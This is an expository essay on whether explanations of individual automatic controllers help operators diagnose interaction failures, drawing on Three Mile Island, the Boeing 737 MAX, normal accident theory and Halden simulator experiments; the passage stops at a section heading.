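# Whether explaining individual AI controllers helps operators diagnose system-level interactions

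## What a controller's explanation contains and what an operator has to find out

Power grids, water systems, chemical plants and cloud data centers run largely on automatic control. A *controller* is an automatic system, rule-based or learned, that reads measurements and acts on equipment or software. Examples include a thermostat and a neural network that switches transmission lines. An *operator* is a person who supervises a running system and steps in when it fails. Researchers have built many tools that explain a learned controller's actions, usually one controller at a time. Earlier researchers who studied industrial accidents argued that the worst failures arise from interactions between components, so it is unclear how much an explanation of one controller helps an operator find such a failure.

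In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson lists what any controller needs: a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out the state of the process, and a model of the process. The model can be very large or, as in a simple thermostat, have only one or two variables. A person who supervises automation needs a model of both the process and the automation's behavior. Explanations of controllers help build the model of the automation. Leveson cites surveys in which many operators of high-tech systems did not understand how their automation worked, so there is a gap for explanations to fill.

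*Diagnosis* means identifying the cause, or combination of causes, of an observed problem well enough to choose a remedy. It does not require a full explanation. For example, an operator has made a diagnosis if they know that two devices are working against each other on the same voltage and that switching either one off will end the problem.

### Failures that no single component accounts for

An *interaction failure* comes from how components affect one another, and no single component's behaviour accounts for it. Leveson's example is a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and begun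 to increase the cooling water flow when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held everything steady, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, and the relief valve opened and released the contents into the atmosphere.

According to Leveson, no component failed. The computer followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence, but the rule didn't account for the danger of holding the water low once the catalyst is in.

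Interaction failures can happen with or without component breakdowns, but the best-known class involves breakdowns. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow (2012) defines a *normal accident* (or system accident) as one where everyone tries very hard to play safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade. His theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The definition doesn't cover the English reactor, where no component had failed. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that the theory leaves out unsafe interactions between components that work as intended.

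Perrow traced normal accidents to two properties of systems. One is *interactive complexity*, which means that a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see or understand at the time. For instance, on a distribution line, a transformer that adjusts voltage in steps can "hunt" against an inverter, the device that connects solar panels or a battery to the grid. Each responds to a voltage that the other is also changing, so the voltage oscillates. *Parameter Conditions to Prevent Voltage Oscillations Caused by LTC-Inverter Hunting* (2021) derives settings that avoid this.

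A system is *tightly coupled* when it has little slack, so a change in one part quickly changes others. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives the example of a dam, where nobody can isolate a failed component and its failure causes others to fail. A dam is tightly coupled but not interactively complex, because people can understand what went wrong. The entry lists "multiple and interacting controls" and indirect information about the system's state among the marks of a complex system.

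### Four kinds of explanation

A *per-controller explanation* is any account of why one controller acted as it did. The most complete is a rule that anyone can read, like the reactor computer's. An operator can use the rule to work out what the controller will do, even in states that have not come up yet. Several cases in later sections involve only simple rule-based automation, not AI. They are relevant because a readable rule is the best explanation a controller could have. If operators who had the rule still could not diagnose an interaction, a more sophisticated explanation of the same controller would probably not have helped them.

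Learned controllers rarely come with such a rule, but researchers can sometimes build one. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network to relieve overloaded lines on a simulated grid with 14 substations, then trained a decision tree to imitate it. The tree has 100 end points and is at most 18 yes-or-no tests deep, so an engineer can read it. It also ran the grid better than the network, lasting the full three simulated weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network. But it chose the same action as the network in only 78.3% of test states, and it relied mainly on which equipment connects where, while the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were. An operator who used the tree to explain the network's actions would be wrong about which action the network chose about one time in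 five.

A *saliency map* displays how strongly each input influenced one model's output. With one, an operator can notice that a controller is acting on a broken sensor, or on something irrelevant. (There are several ways to compute such a map, and they can disagree.)

A stated reason is an account in words, such as a language model's own description of why it took a step. It is quick to read and needs no training to follow, but it may not describe the controller accurately. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that a model's fluent rationale need not reflect the computation that produced its output.

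Examining a network's internals avoids that problem, at least in principle, by tracing a decision to particular parts of the network. This can show an operator what the controller computed, even if its stated reason is different. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that many of these methods assume a few components are mostly responsible for a failure, and that methods that can handle a failure spread over many time steps are scarce.

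Operators have little practical experience interpreting explanations from learned controllers or diagnosing how those controllers interact. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) described AI decision support in transmission grid control rooms as still in its infancy. GridOptions, one of the first such tools, leaves the operator in full control.

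### Two controllers and one quantity

Suppose two controllers each adjust the same voltage to keep it at a target. Call the deviation from the target *x*. At every step, each controller subtracts 1.2*x* from the voltage. Either one alone turns a deviation of *x* into *x* − 1.2*x* = −0.2*x*, a slight overshoot that dies out within a few steps. With both running, the deviation becomes *x* − 1.2*x* − 1.2*x* = −1.4*x*, and the voltage swings further from the target at every step.

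| Step | Deviation with one controller | Deviation with both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 3 | −0.008 | −2.74 |

Neither controller is faulty, so replacing either with a new one of the same type changes nothing. At step 1 each reads a deviation of −1.4 and adds 1.68, as its rule requires, and together they push the quantity to 1.96 above target. An operator who asks why each correction was so large gets the same correct and sensible explanation for both, that the deviation was large.

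Yet an operator who has both rules, and who knows that both controllers act on the same quantity, can predict the failure by adding the controllers' gains, where a controller's gain is the multiple of *x* it subtracts. If the gains sum to *K*, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − *K*, so the deviation dies out only when *K* is between 0 and 2. Here *K* is 2.4, so the deviation grows. The operator can also work out the remedy from this sum. Switching one controller off, or halving both gains, lowers *K* to 1.2 and brings the multiplier back to −0.2.

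This only works if the explanation contains the gain. A saliency map that ranks inputs by relative influence would show, for each controller, that only the deviation had any influence. The map would look the same if the gains were 0.6, a value at which the pair is harmless.

### The three requirements

An operator can diagnose an interaction failure from per-controller explanations only if they have an explanation from every controller involved, know how the controllers affect one another, and can work out the combined effect in time. These three requirements are the basis for comparing the cases that follow.

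If three controllers each have a gain of 0.9, the gains sum to 2.7, the multiplier is −1.7, and the deviation grows. An operator who has correct explanations from only two of them gets a sum of 1.8 and a multiplier of −0.8, and wrongly concludes that the swings will die out.

Operators have to learn how the controllers affect one another from a source other than the explanations, because "subtract 1.2*x*" contains nothing about a second device. The same is true of real voltage control. Many inverters follow a "droop" rule, in which each measures the voltage at its own location and adjusts its reactive power (the part of alternating-current power that props voltage up or pulls it down) in proportion to the deviation. *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) gives a stability condition for a group of them. It builds a matrix from the slope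 of each inverter's rule and a table of sensitivities, which records how much a change in reactive power at one location changes the voltage at another. The group is stable near its resting point if all the matrix's eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. In the two-controller example, the matrix reduces to the single number −1.4. An explanation of each inverter would contain its slope but not the sensitivities, which are properties of the wires. According to the paper, giving every inverter the same slope also makes the system prone to instability, so a setting that is safe at one location may be unsafe if every inverter uses it.

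The combined effect is harder to work out on larger networks. *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power* (2015) predicts that droop control is more likely to become unstable on large distribution networks, where operators also can't add up the controllers' effects in their heads. Learned controllers make this harder still, because their response need not be a fixed multiple of any quantity. Two controllers that each follow a 100-leaf decision tree have up to 10,000 combinations of leaves, and predicting their behavior over many steps requires following the grid from one combination to the next.

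The time the operator has depends on the length of a step. In the two-controller example, the deviation grows to about 29 times its starting size in ten steps. That takes fifty minutes with five-minute steps, as in Dmitruka and Freivalds's simulated grid, and one second with steps of a tenth of a second.

Shared control of this kind is known to cause problems. Leveson reports a study of the steel industry by Leplat, who found that 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of co-activity, although these areas were only a small part of the total. The figure may not apply to software.

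### Raw material, or the same problem one level up

One view is that any diagnosis requires per-controller explanations, since an operator can't add two controllers' gains without knowing each one. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that a broader role for AI components makes a system less comprehensible and so leads to more normal accidents. If so, making the components comprehensible again should prevent some of these accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists policies that encourage explainable AI as one way to reduce the risk of normal accidents, along with restrictions on the autonomy and speed of AI systems.

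Some accidents do involve a misunderstanding of one automated system. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, typed "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo. The flight computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Leveson lists many contributing factors, including training and the lack of a worldwide naming standard, but an explanation of how the computer matched names would have been directly relevant to the mistake.

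The opposing view is that explanations move the unsolved problem from individual components to the whole system. Zhu and colleagues state this view most clearly, writing about systems in which several language-model agents work together. They imagine an observer who wants to know why such a system failed and has saliency maps from its perception, attention weights from its reasoning and logs of its actions. These give the observer highlighted pixels, highlighted words and a list of actions, with no common unit for comparing them. Errors can also carry over from one step to later ones. A perception error at step *t* may constrain the reasoning at *t* + 2, influence the choice of tool at *t* + 4 and only become a visible failure at *t* + 7, and an explanation of any one step does not account for the whole path. The case is hypothetical, and Zhu and colleagues did not test their argument on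 people.

In safety science, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that good properties of a component are necessary but do not establish the safety of the system around it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly states that "a system of safe agents is not necessarily a safe system of agents". In energy research, *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) explains a learned controller for one building but leaves the alignment of such local controllers with the goals of the wider grid to future research.

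The two views partly agree, since Zhu and colleagues also call component-level explanations essential. They disagree about how much work remains once an operator has those explanations. In the two-controller example, the operator only has to do one addition, but most of the diagnosis may remain for a team of agents whose explanations have no common unit.

### Diagnosis during an emergency and afterwards

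How much investigation an operator has time for depends on when the diagnosis happens. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), wrote that normal accidents are "incomprehensible when they occur". Operators usually assume that something they understand is happening instead, and act on that assumption. The signals that could have warned them make sense only in retrospect. Dulac and colleagues add that in a tightly coupled system, events escalate before operators can understand the situation and correct it.

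Diagnosing the interaction is much easier for an investigator afterwards than for the operator at the time. Suppose that, in the two-controller example, protective equipment disconnects everything once the deviation passes ten times its starting size, which happens at step 7. The operator has fewer than seven steps to collect both rules, learn that the controllers share a quantity, add the gains and act. The investigator can take a month over the same calculation, ask for an explanation that was missing at the time, and replay the sequence in a simulator with one controller switched off.

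Kroll and colleagues observe that accident studies often reveal system-level problems only in retrospect, and quote the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". An explanation that didn't help the operator on shift may still lead an engineer to lower the gains before the next incident. But a successful investigation is weak evidence that anyone at the controls could have made the same diagnosis at the time.

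## Three Mile Island and the dispute over normal accidents

On March 28, 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water for more than two hours through a valve that its operators believed was closed. The plant's automatic equipment used no AI and followed simple rules, such as opening a valve when the pressure passed a set point, but the operators struggled to work out what the plant as a whole was doing.

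### The accident as a diagnosis problem

The reactor heated water in a closed loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. One tank on the loop, the pressurizer, held water with a cushion of steam on top. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor core, so the operators judged how full the system was from the level in the pressurizer.

At about 4 a.m., the pumps that fed the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling loop could no longer shed its heat, the pressure rose, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened to let steam out. The reactor shut down within seconds, although its fuel still gave off heat. Once the pressure had dropped, the control system signalled the relief valve to close, but the valve stuck open.

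The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, often called the Kemeny Commission, found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. An emergency system then automatically began injecting water into the loop. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators feared that the plant was "going solid", or filling with water until no steam cushion remained. They cut the injection from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that if they had left the injection alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve open.

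Shortly after 6 a.m., someone arriving for the next shift noticed how hot the pipe downstream of the relief valve was and closed the block valve, a backup valve in the same line. That stopped the leak, but by then the core was running short of water. The Commission estimated that the metal cladding failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods.

### Would better information about each component have revealed the leak?

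Better information about the relief valve alone would probably have helped the operators at Three Mile Island. If the light had shown the valve's true position, they would have known it was open and could have closed the block valve immediately. This is good evidence for giving operators information about single components. But the operators lacked a measurement, and an explanation of the controller would not have supplied it. A correct explanation would have been that the pressure had fallen below the closing point, so the control system signaled the valve to close. That would have strengthened their mistaken belief that the valve was closed, because an explanation of a controller covers what it signaled and why, but not whether the equipment responded.

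The temperature in the downstream pipe could also have revealed the leak. Perrow reports that the operators read 230 degrees on a live display, but a printout that arrived an hour or so later showed 285, which would have led them to act differently. He suspects they misread the display because the higher number did not fit what they thought was happening. They also had reason to discount readings from that pipe, because the valve had been leaking for weeks.

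The water level in the pressurizer really was high, so better information about its gauge would not have helped. Steam was escaping from the top of the tank, which lowered the pressure there and drew in water from the rest of the loop. Meanwhile, water in the core was turning to steam. The operators needed to know that a leak at the top of the pressurizer can make its level rise while the core runs short of water. No description of the gauge, the valve or the injection system alone would include this, because it depends on how the parts affect one another.

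The injection system started because the pressure was low, so an explanation of its action would have given the operators a fact they already knew. One supervisor later testified that they had thought the low pressure might be "shrink", a familiar contraction of the coolant when the loop cools quickly.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. An explanation attached to every alarm would have given them more to read. The printer that logged the alarms ran about an hour and a half behind and at one point jammed. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognized the danger of too many alarms at the design stage but never resolved it.

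Finding the open valve was only part of the diagnosis. After someone closed the block valve, the operators still did not know how much water the core was missing. The President's Commission describes significant delays before managers and engineers fully recognized the damage. Perrow writes that one supervisor believed on the first morning that the core was significantly damaged but told no one else at the plant, and that others did not reach this conclusion until a day or more later. Burning hydrogen also caused a sharp rise in pressure, which was another clue, but operators dismissed it as a possible instrument malfunction. Some instruments were in fact malfunctioning. An indicator of the valve's actual position would probably have prevented all this if someone had acted on it in the first minutes. Two hours later, it would have shown where the water had gone but not how much remained.

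On September 24, 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same type of relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose, the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the injection, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. But the Davis-Besse operators found the open valve and closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. They also had more margin for error, because their reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, compared with 97 percent at Three Mile Island.

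So operators could solve the problem, at least under easier conditions, but identifying the faulty part did not clear up everything for them. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, recalls that the crew were reluctant to restart the injection even after they understood why the level reading had gone off the scale. The level was still high, and they had learned in training to go by it.

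### Perrow's argument

Perrow wrote a paper on the organizational side of the accident for the President's Commission, then built his theory around it. *High reliability organizations (2019)* quotes the summary from his later book: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

His argument begins with how ordinary the individual failures were. Operators at the plant testified that, with one or two thousand valves, they expected to find one or two in the wrong position now and then. One knew of about five such cases in the unit's short history. Even ammonia plants, a mature technology, averaged 10 or 11 shutdowns a year. Most such failures do no harm, because a backup takes over or someone isolates the faulty part. But in a tightly coupled plant with many possible interactions, a few will eventually combine in a way nobody planned for.

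Nobody can train operators for every combination of failures. A plant with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million triples. Perrow notes that the nuclear industry therefore trained operators for accidents the designers had anticipated, which generally had one major cause. Operators trained this way will try to fit a new combination into a familiar pattern. The supervisor who mentioned "shrink" also testified that the crew knew they were seeing something different, but based each decision on something they knew about. Officials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, said they would know what to do if only they had a simple pipe break.

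This is what Perrow means by calling a normal accident incomprehensible at the time. He is describing people under time pressure with partial information, and he doesn't deny that investigators can reconstruct the sequence. He thinks their reconstruction is part of the reason operators get the blame. The log that Babcock & Wilcox published after the accident, accurate to a tenth of a second, left out the noise and kept the readings that turned out to matter, so the crew's mistakes look obvious to someone reading it.

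Cutting the injection is Perrow's main example of what he calls a retrospective error. Some of the manufacturer's own experts shared the operators' fear of going solid. One member of the President's Commission pointed out that operators have to decide whether to cut the injection before they can know that doing so is wrong. Operators who depart from procedure successfully also get no credit, because nobody investigates an accident that did not happen. The Commission nevertheless put most of the blame on the operators, while the Essex Corporation, a consultant to the NRC, blamed equipment design, the presentation of information, procedures and training. Perrow adds that owners have an interest in describing an accident as one broken valve plus one human mistake, because both can be fixed and the plant can stay open.

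He is also pessimistic about safety devices. He writes that normal accidents grow with the complexity of the system, "including the complexity added by the safety features". Dulac and colleagues retell one of his examples, the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

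### Could explanation tools make matters worse?

An explanation tool is one more component, so Perrow's argument about safety features should apply to it too. The indicator light at Three Mile Island is a close precedent. The unit's relief valve had failed once before, when operators could not easily tell whether it was open, so the plant added the light to help them. The plant chose the cheaper design, which showed the signal sent to the valve instead of the valve's position. On the morning of the accident, the operators relied on the light and disregarded other evidence.

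A tool that only reads data cannot block a pipe, as the zirconium did, but it can do harm by misleading operators, distracting them, or interfering with equipment that shares its computer or sensors. The light misled operators, and the alarms distracted them. Whether a tool does more harm than good depends on how often its output is right and on what operators would do without it. Nobody can rerun the accident without the light to find out what the operators would have done.

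The chance that at least one explanation is wrong also grows with the number of explanations. Suppose 100 controllers each have an explanation that is correct 99 percent of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. If the failure involves only five controllers, the chance that all five explanations are correct is about 95 percent, but the operator first has to know which five to look at.

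Perrow also reports that a Babcock & Wilcox official was reluctant to recommend a gauge for the water level in the core because it would increase other problems. Without that gauge, the operators had to guess the level, so a general suspicion of added components can discourage adding even the most useful ones.

### Whether accidents of this kind are inevitable

Dulac and colleagues agree that interactive complexity and tight coupling make systems more dangerous, but think Perrow is wrong to conclude that accidents are inevitable. In their view, he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and is right that it adds complexity, but other remedies remove it. Engineers can use less hazardous materials, decouple parts of the system, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug them in wrongly. Engineers also do not have to predict every accident, since a ship can carry lifeboats without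 anyone having listed all the ways it might sink.

Perrow's own account of Three Mile Island includes such a remedy. The reactor was originally designed to keep running when the turbine shut down, which saved money but relied on the relief valve. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox changed the design so that the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did. This made the valve less critical without adding another layer of protection. Perrow accepts that some designs are safer than others, though he holds that design changes cannot prevent normal accidents. Dulac and colleagues accept that tightly coupled designs exist because they are often more efficient, so the practical disagreement is partly about how much efficiency owners should give up.

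*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) checks Perrow's theory against accident records. Perrow classes aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet commercial aircraft have a very low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He puts manufacturing in the safest part of his chart, but many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow acknowledged that he might have inferred some systems' complexity and coupling from their accident rates, which would make the classification circular.

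A defender could reply that total accident rates are the wrong test, because the theory covers only accidents that come from unexpected interactions, and mining can be dangerous for other reasons. But testing the theory would then require a separate count of normal accidents, and the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's concepts are too poorly defined to settle which accidents qualify.

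The other objection from Leveson's group, that Perrow leaves out unsafe interactions between working components, bears more directly on explanations. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft deployed its legs during descent, the legs produced spurious signals, as such legs normally do. The programmers had been told that these signals would indicate a landing, so the software treated them as one and shut down the engines too early. Perrow could answer that he counts design errors as failures, and that nobody had designed for this combination. Even so, an operator looking for a broken part in such a case will not find one. If the software had explained that it cut the engines because it detected a landing, that explanation would have been faithful to its rule.

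Three Mile Island did have a broken part, but Derivan's account suggests that the more damaging half of the accident was of this second type. He says Babcock & Wilcox trained operators to control the injection by the pressurizer level, which was correct for a leak in the water-filled part of the system. An operator who failed to apply this rule in the company's simulator could fail the certification exam. But neither Babcock & Wilcox nor its competitor Westinghouse understood that a leak from the steam space at the top of the pressurizer would raise the level. The rule, the gauge and the injection system all worked as intended, and together they led the crew to starve the core of water.

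Derivan is not a neutral witness, since his own crew made the same decision, and his claim that the official investigators deliberately left this out is speculation. But his technical point has support from a 1977 memo in which a Babcock & Wilcox engineer assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a loss of coolant.

According to Leveson and colleagues, information about the whole system would have helped. They argue that operators who make decisions in real time usually need it, unless one available action is always safe. A junior sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing without knowing much else, because aborting is almost always safe there. A pilot who aborts a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of another aircraft. The operators at Three Mile Island knew of no such safe option, since too little injection could uncover the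 core and too much could fill the system. Perrow reports that new instructions, which favored leaving the injection on, proved dangerous when another plant followed them a few months later.

### Whether Three Mile Island was a normal accident

More basically, the theory may not fit its own main example. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argues that management failures, especially failures to communicate information, readily explain the accident. He notes that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and says the management explanation does so equally well.

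Plenty of evidence shows that warnings were ignored. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, describe the accident as an exact replica of events at plants in Ohio and Switzerland. More than a year earlier, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had analyzed what happens when the pressurizer level rises while pressure falls. Both the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the NRC received his analysis. After the event at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant, Babcock & Wilcox engineers proposed warning every plant with the same equipment against cutting the injection too early, but their memo stalled in the customer service division. When a colleague finally asked the division's manager about it at a water cooler, he answered that there was no problem, and the colleague couldn't tell which problem he meant. *GAO's Three Mile Island (1980)*, a review of eight investigations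 by the audit office of the US Congress, adds that the NRC had known about many of the plant's deficiencies for some time.

Perrow had discussed these warnings twenty years before Hopkins's article and argued that they stood out only after the accident. Utilities sent about 2,000 event reports a year to the NRC, which had no reasonable system for analyzing them. The customer service manager insisted that the memo had been a low priority, and Perrow thought he was right, given what the company knew at the time. An operator who had read the warning would also have needed to remember it in an emergency and recognize that it applied.

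This reply is convincing about the operators but less so about the manufacturer. An engineer had described the interaction in writing, and it had then happened at a real plant, so the company could have understood it before the accident. It needed to compare two documents and had months to do so. Hopkins's explanation is also incomplete, because better communication would not have been enough if the message omitted the physics. According to Derivan, the first memo after Davis-Besse reported that operators had cut the injection without regard to pressure, but did not mention that the plant had behaved in a way nobody expected.

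The dispute matters for explanations of controllers because it changes where the missing knowledge should have come from. If Perrow is right, operators will keep meeting interactions that nobody has described and will have to work them out from what the control room shows them. If Hopkins is right, someone has often described the interaction already, and it would be more useful to get that description to the people on shift. In either case, explaining each controller separately would not have supplied the missing knowledge.

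### Normal accident theory applied to AI

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, apply Perrow's theory to AI and conclude that a normal accident is only a matter of time. They illustrate complexity by comparing older and newer machine translation. Older systems worked in separate steps, and developers could check the output of each before passing it on. A modern system translates in one neural network, without those checkpoints. They illustrate coupling with applications in which one model's output becomes another's input, so that errors carry forward. They wrote that few systems did this at the time, but expected more to follow. Developers now build teams of language-model agents that pass work to one another.

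They add two properties to Perrow's pair. One is availability. Anyone with a computer can obtain an AI model, whereas few people can build a reactor, so failures can begin in many more places. The other is incompleteness, meaning that models work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may do worse on data unlike their training data. This makes it harder to distinguish a failed component from a working one, because a model that is right 80 percent of the time may be performing as its developers expected when it makes an error, whereas a valve that sticks open has departed from its specification.

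The article illustrates its argument with examples but does not test the theory. It places current and future AI on Perrow's chart by judgment, so Leveson and colleagues' complaint about his classification applies here too. It mentions one death, of an applicant in India who starved after an automated system denied them food rations, but the incidents it connects to Perrow's framework are mild, such as children ordering toys through a voice assistant without their parents' knowledge.

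They propose two kinds of remedy. The first is robust and explainable systems, which could make each model easier to understand but would leave the connections between models unchanged. The second is a check between models. For a self-driving car that takes instructions through a language model, they suggest a confirmation screen that asks the user before carrying out an operation. This loosens the coupling directly, because an error in the language model no longer passes straight to the brakes or the steering. It protects the passengers only if the user can judge whether the operation is safe in the current situation. The operators at Three Mile Island had that kind of control over the injection system, but they misjudged the situation and reduced the flow of water.

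## Experiments with reactor operators and air traffic controllers

Researchers can stage an emergency in a simulator, test working professionals on it, and repeat it with different displays, which they can't do with a real accident. Much of the work on nuclear plants comes from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway with a simulated control room. The plant automation in the nuclear experiments below followed fixed rules and procedures and did not use AI.

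### Making local controllers visible

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in which licensed crews ran a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. The experiments tested automation transparency, the design principle that operators should be able to see directly what the automation is responsible for, what its goals are and what it is doing.

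The first two experiments applied the principle to automatic devices that each control a small part of the plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes five types. Interlocks block certain actions when safety is at stake. Regulating controllers adjust quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations keep values within their operating range, and protections keep them within safety limits. Programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order. All five are controllers in the broad sense.

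Such devices can easily confuse an operator who can't see what they are doing. Suppose an operator orders a pump to start and nothing happens. The pump may be broken and need a mechanic, or an interlock may be holding it off because the tank that feeds it is nearly empty and needs refilling. A display of the interlock's state and the condition that triggered it shows the operator which problem to fix.

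In both experiments, transparency appeared to improve the crews' performance, as expected. This is probably the best evidence that per-controller explanations help trained operators. The crews were unusually well placed to use them, because the displays covered many kinds of device and licensed operators already know a good deal about how the parts of a plant affect one another. They therefore nearly met two of the three requirements for diagnosing an interaction failure, and mainly had to work out the combined effect in time.

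It isn't clear that the operators ever had to diagnose an interaction between devices. Skraaning and Jamieson's summary describes benefits for human performance in general, and mentions no scenario in which several devices worked as designed but caused trouble together. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (2002) describes two related Halden experiments that tested how operators handled two types of automation malfunction. One of the interfaces gave them explicit information about the automation. Such information helps more easily with a malfunction than with an interaction failure, since the operator is looking for one misbehaving device and a display of its activity may be enough to expose it.

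### One hidden function on the Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when operators don't know what a single automatic function does. The function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional flight control software, not AI. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, analyses the crashes as a failure of transparency.

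Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, mounted further forward and higher on the wing than on earlier 737s. This made pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply during takeoff and risk a stall. MCAS was meant to make the new model handle like the old ones. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. On a Lion Air flight in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS when the nose was not too high. The pilots struggled against it, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

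Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. Early on, it considered a warning light for MCAS failures, but it later merged this with another system's failure light. Boeing's meeting minutes included a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification and training.

If a message had explained that MCAS was lowering the nose because a sensor indicated a steep climb, the pilots would have known which system they were fighting and which reading to doubt. Skraaning and colleagues think such transparency could have helped the pilots "tremendously". This is a very clear case for per-controller explanations, because the pilots lacked knowledge about one function with a simple rule.

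Even so, knowing the rule may not have been enough. By some accounts, Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, but pilots could have known about it by the time of the Ethiopian Airlines crash more than four months later. However, the pilots had little time, and a description read beforehand is less useful than a live indication.

Skraaning and colleagues accept that some automatic functions can stay hidden. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little reason to explain it to the driver. They also speculate that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had needed consistent readings from several sensors before acting. This would have changed the controller's design and required no explanation.

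### Automation that carries out procedures

In Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment, an automated agent took over the plant's procedures, the sequences of actions that operators normally carry out. Dedicated displays showed the crew what it was doing. The benefits from the first two experiments did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that transparency works for such agents as it does for local devices.

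The third experiment was apparently one that Halden ran in 2009. Skraaning and colleagues cite it as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. The automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent of reactor power and did basic monitoring along the way. The operators supported the automation when systems failed. They were not used to automation that took active control of a whole plant.

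Jamieson and Skraaning checked whether the crews had stopped paying attention because they had less to do. They screened the performance data, video, simulator logs and interviews for moments when operators had lost track of the plant, and found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 where the operators had kept up. After experts examined the 17 cases, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

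The experiment may also have been too complicated to detect a benefit, since it varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty as well as transparency. The agent's displays may also have been poor. One failed replication isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, or to show that transparency is useless for more capable automation.

Evidence from outside the nuclear industry is mixed too. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed experiments on a US military model that defines levels of how much an automated agent should reveal about itself. Task performance only sometimes rose with the level. Effects on operators' awareness of the situation were weak or absent, and the experimental designs differed so much that the results are hard to compare.

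The third experiment provides little evidence about interactions between controllers, because an agent that runs a whole procedure is still one controller. But it is relevant to one way of dealing with those interactions, which is to give operators a single "meta-agent" instead of many agents that each work on a component or subsystem. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, agree with Perrow that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They ask which arrangement operators of highly automated plants should have, but found no useful guidance in the research on levels of automation, the main tradition in their field for deciding how to divide work between people and machines.

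Combining the explanations in time is hard for the operator, so a meta-agent could do it instead. The operator would then have to judge whether the meta-agent had combined them correctly. Based on the third experiment, displaying the meta-agent's activity may not be enough to let the operator do this.

### Displays of the whole process

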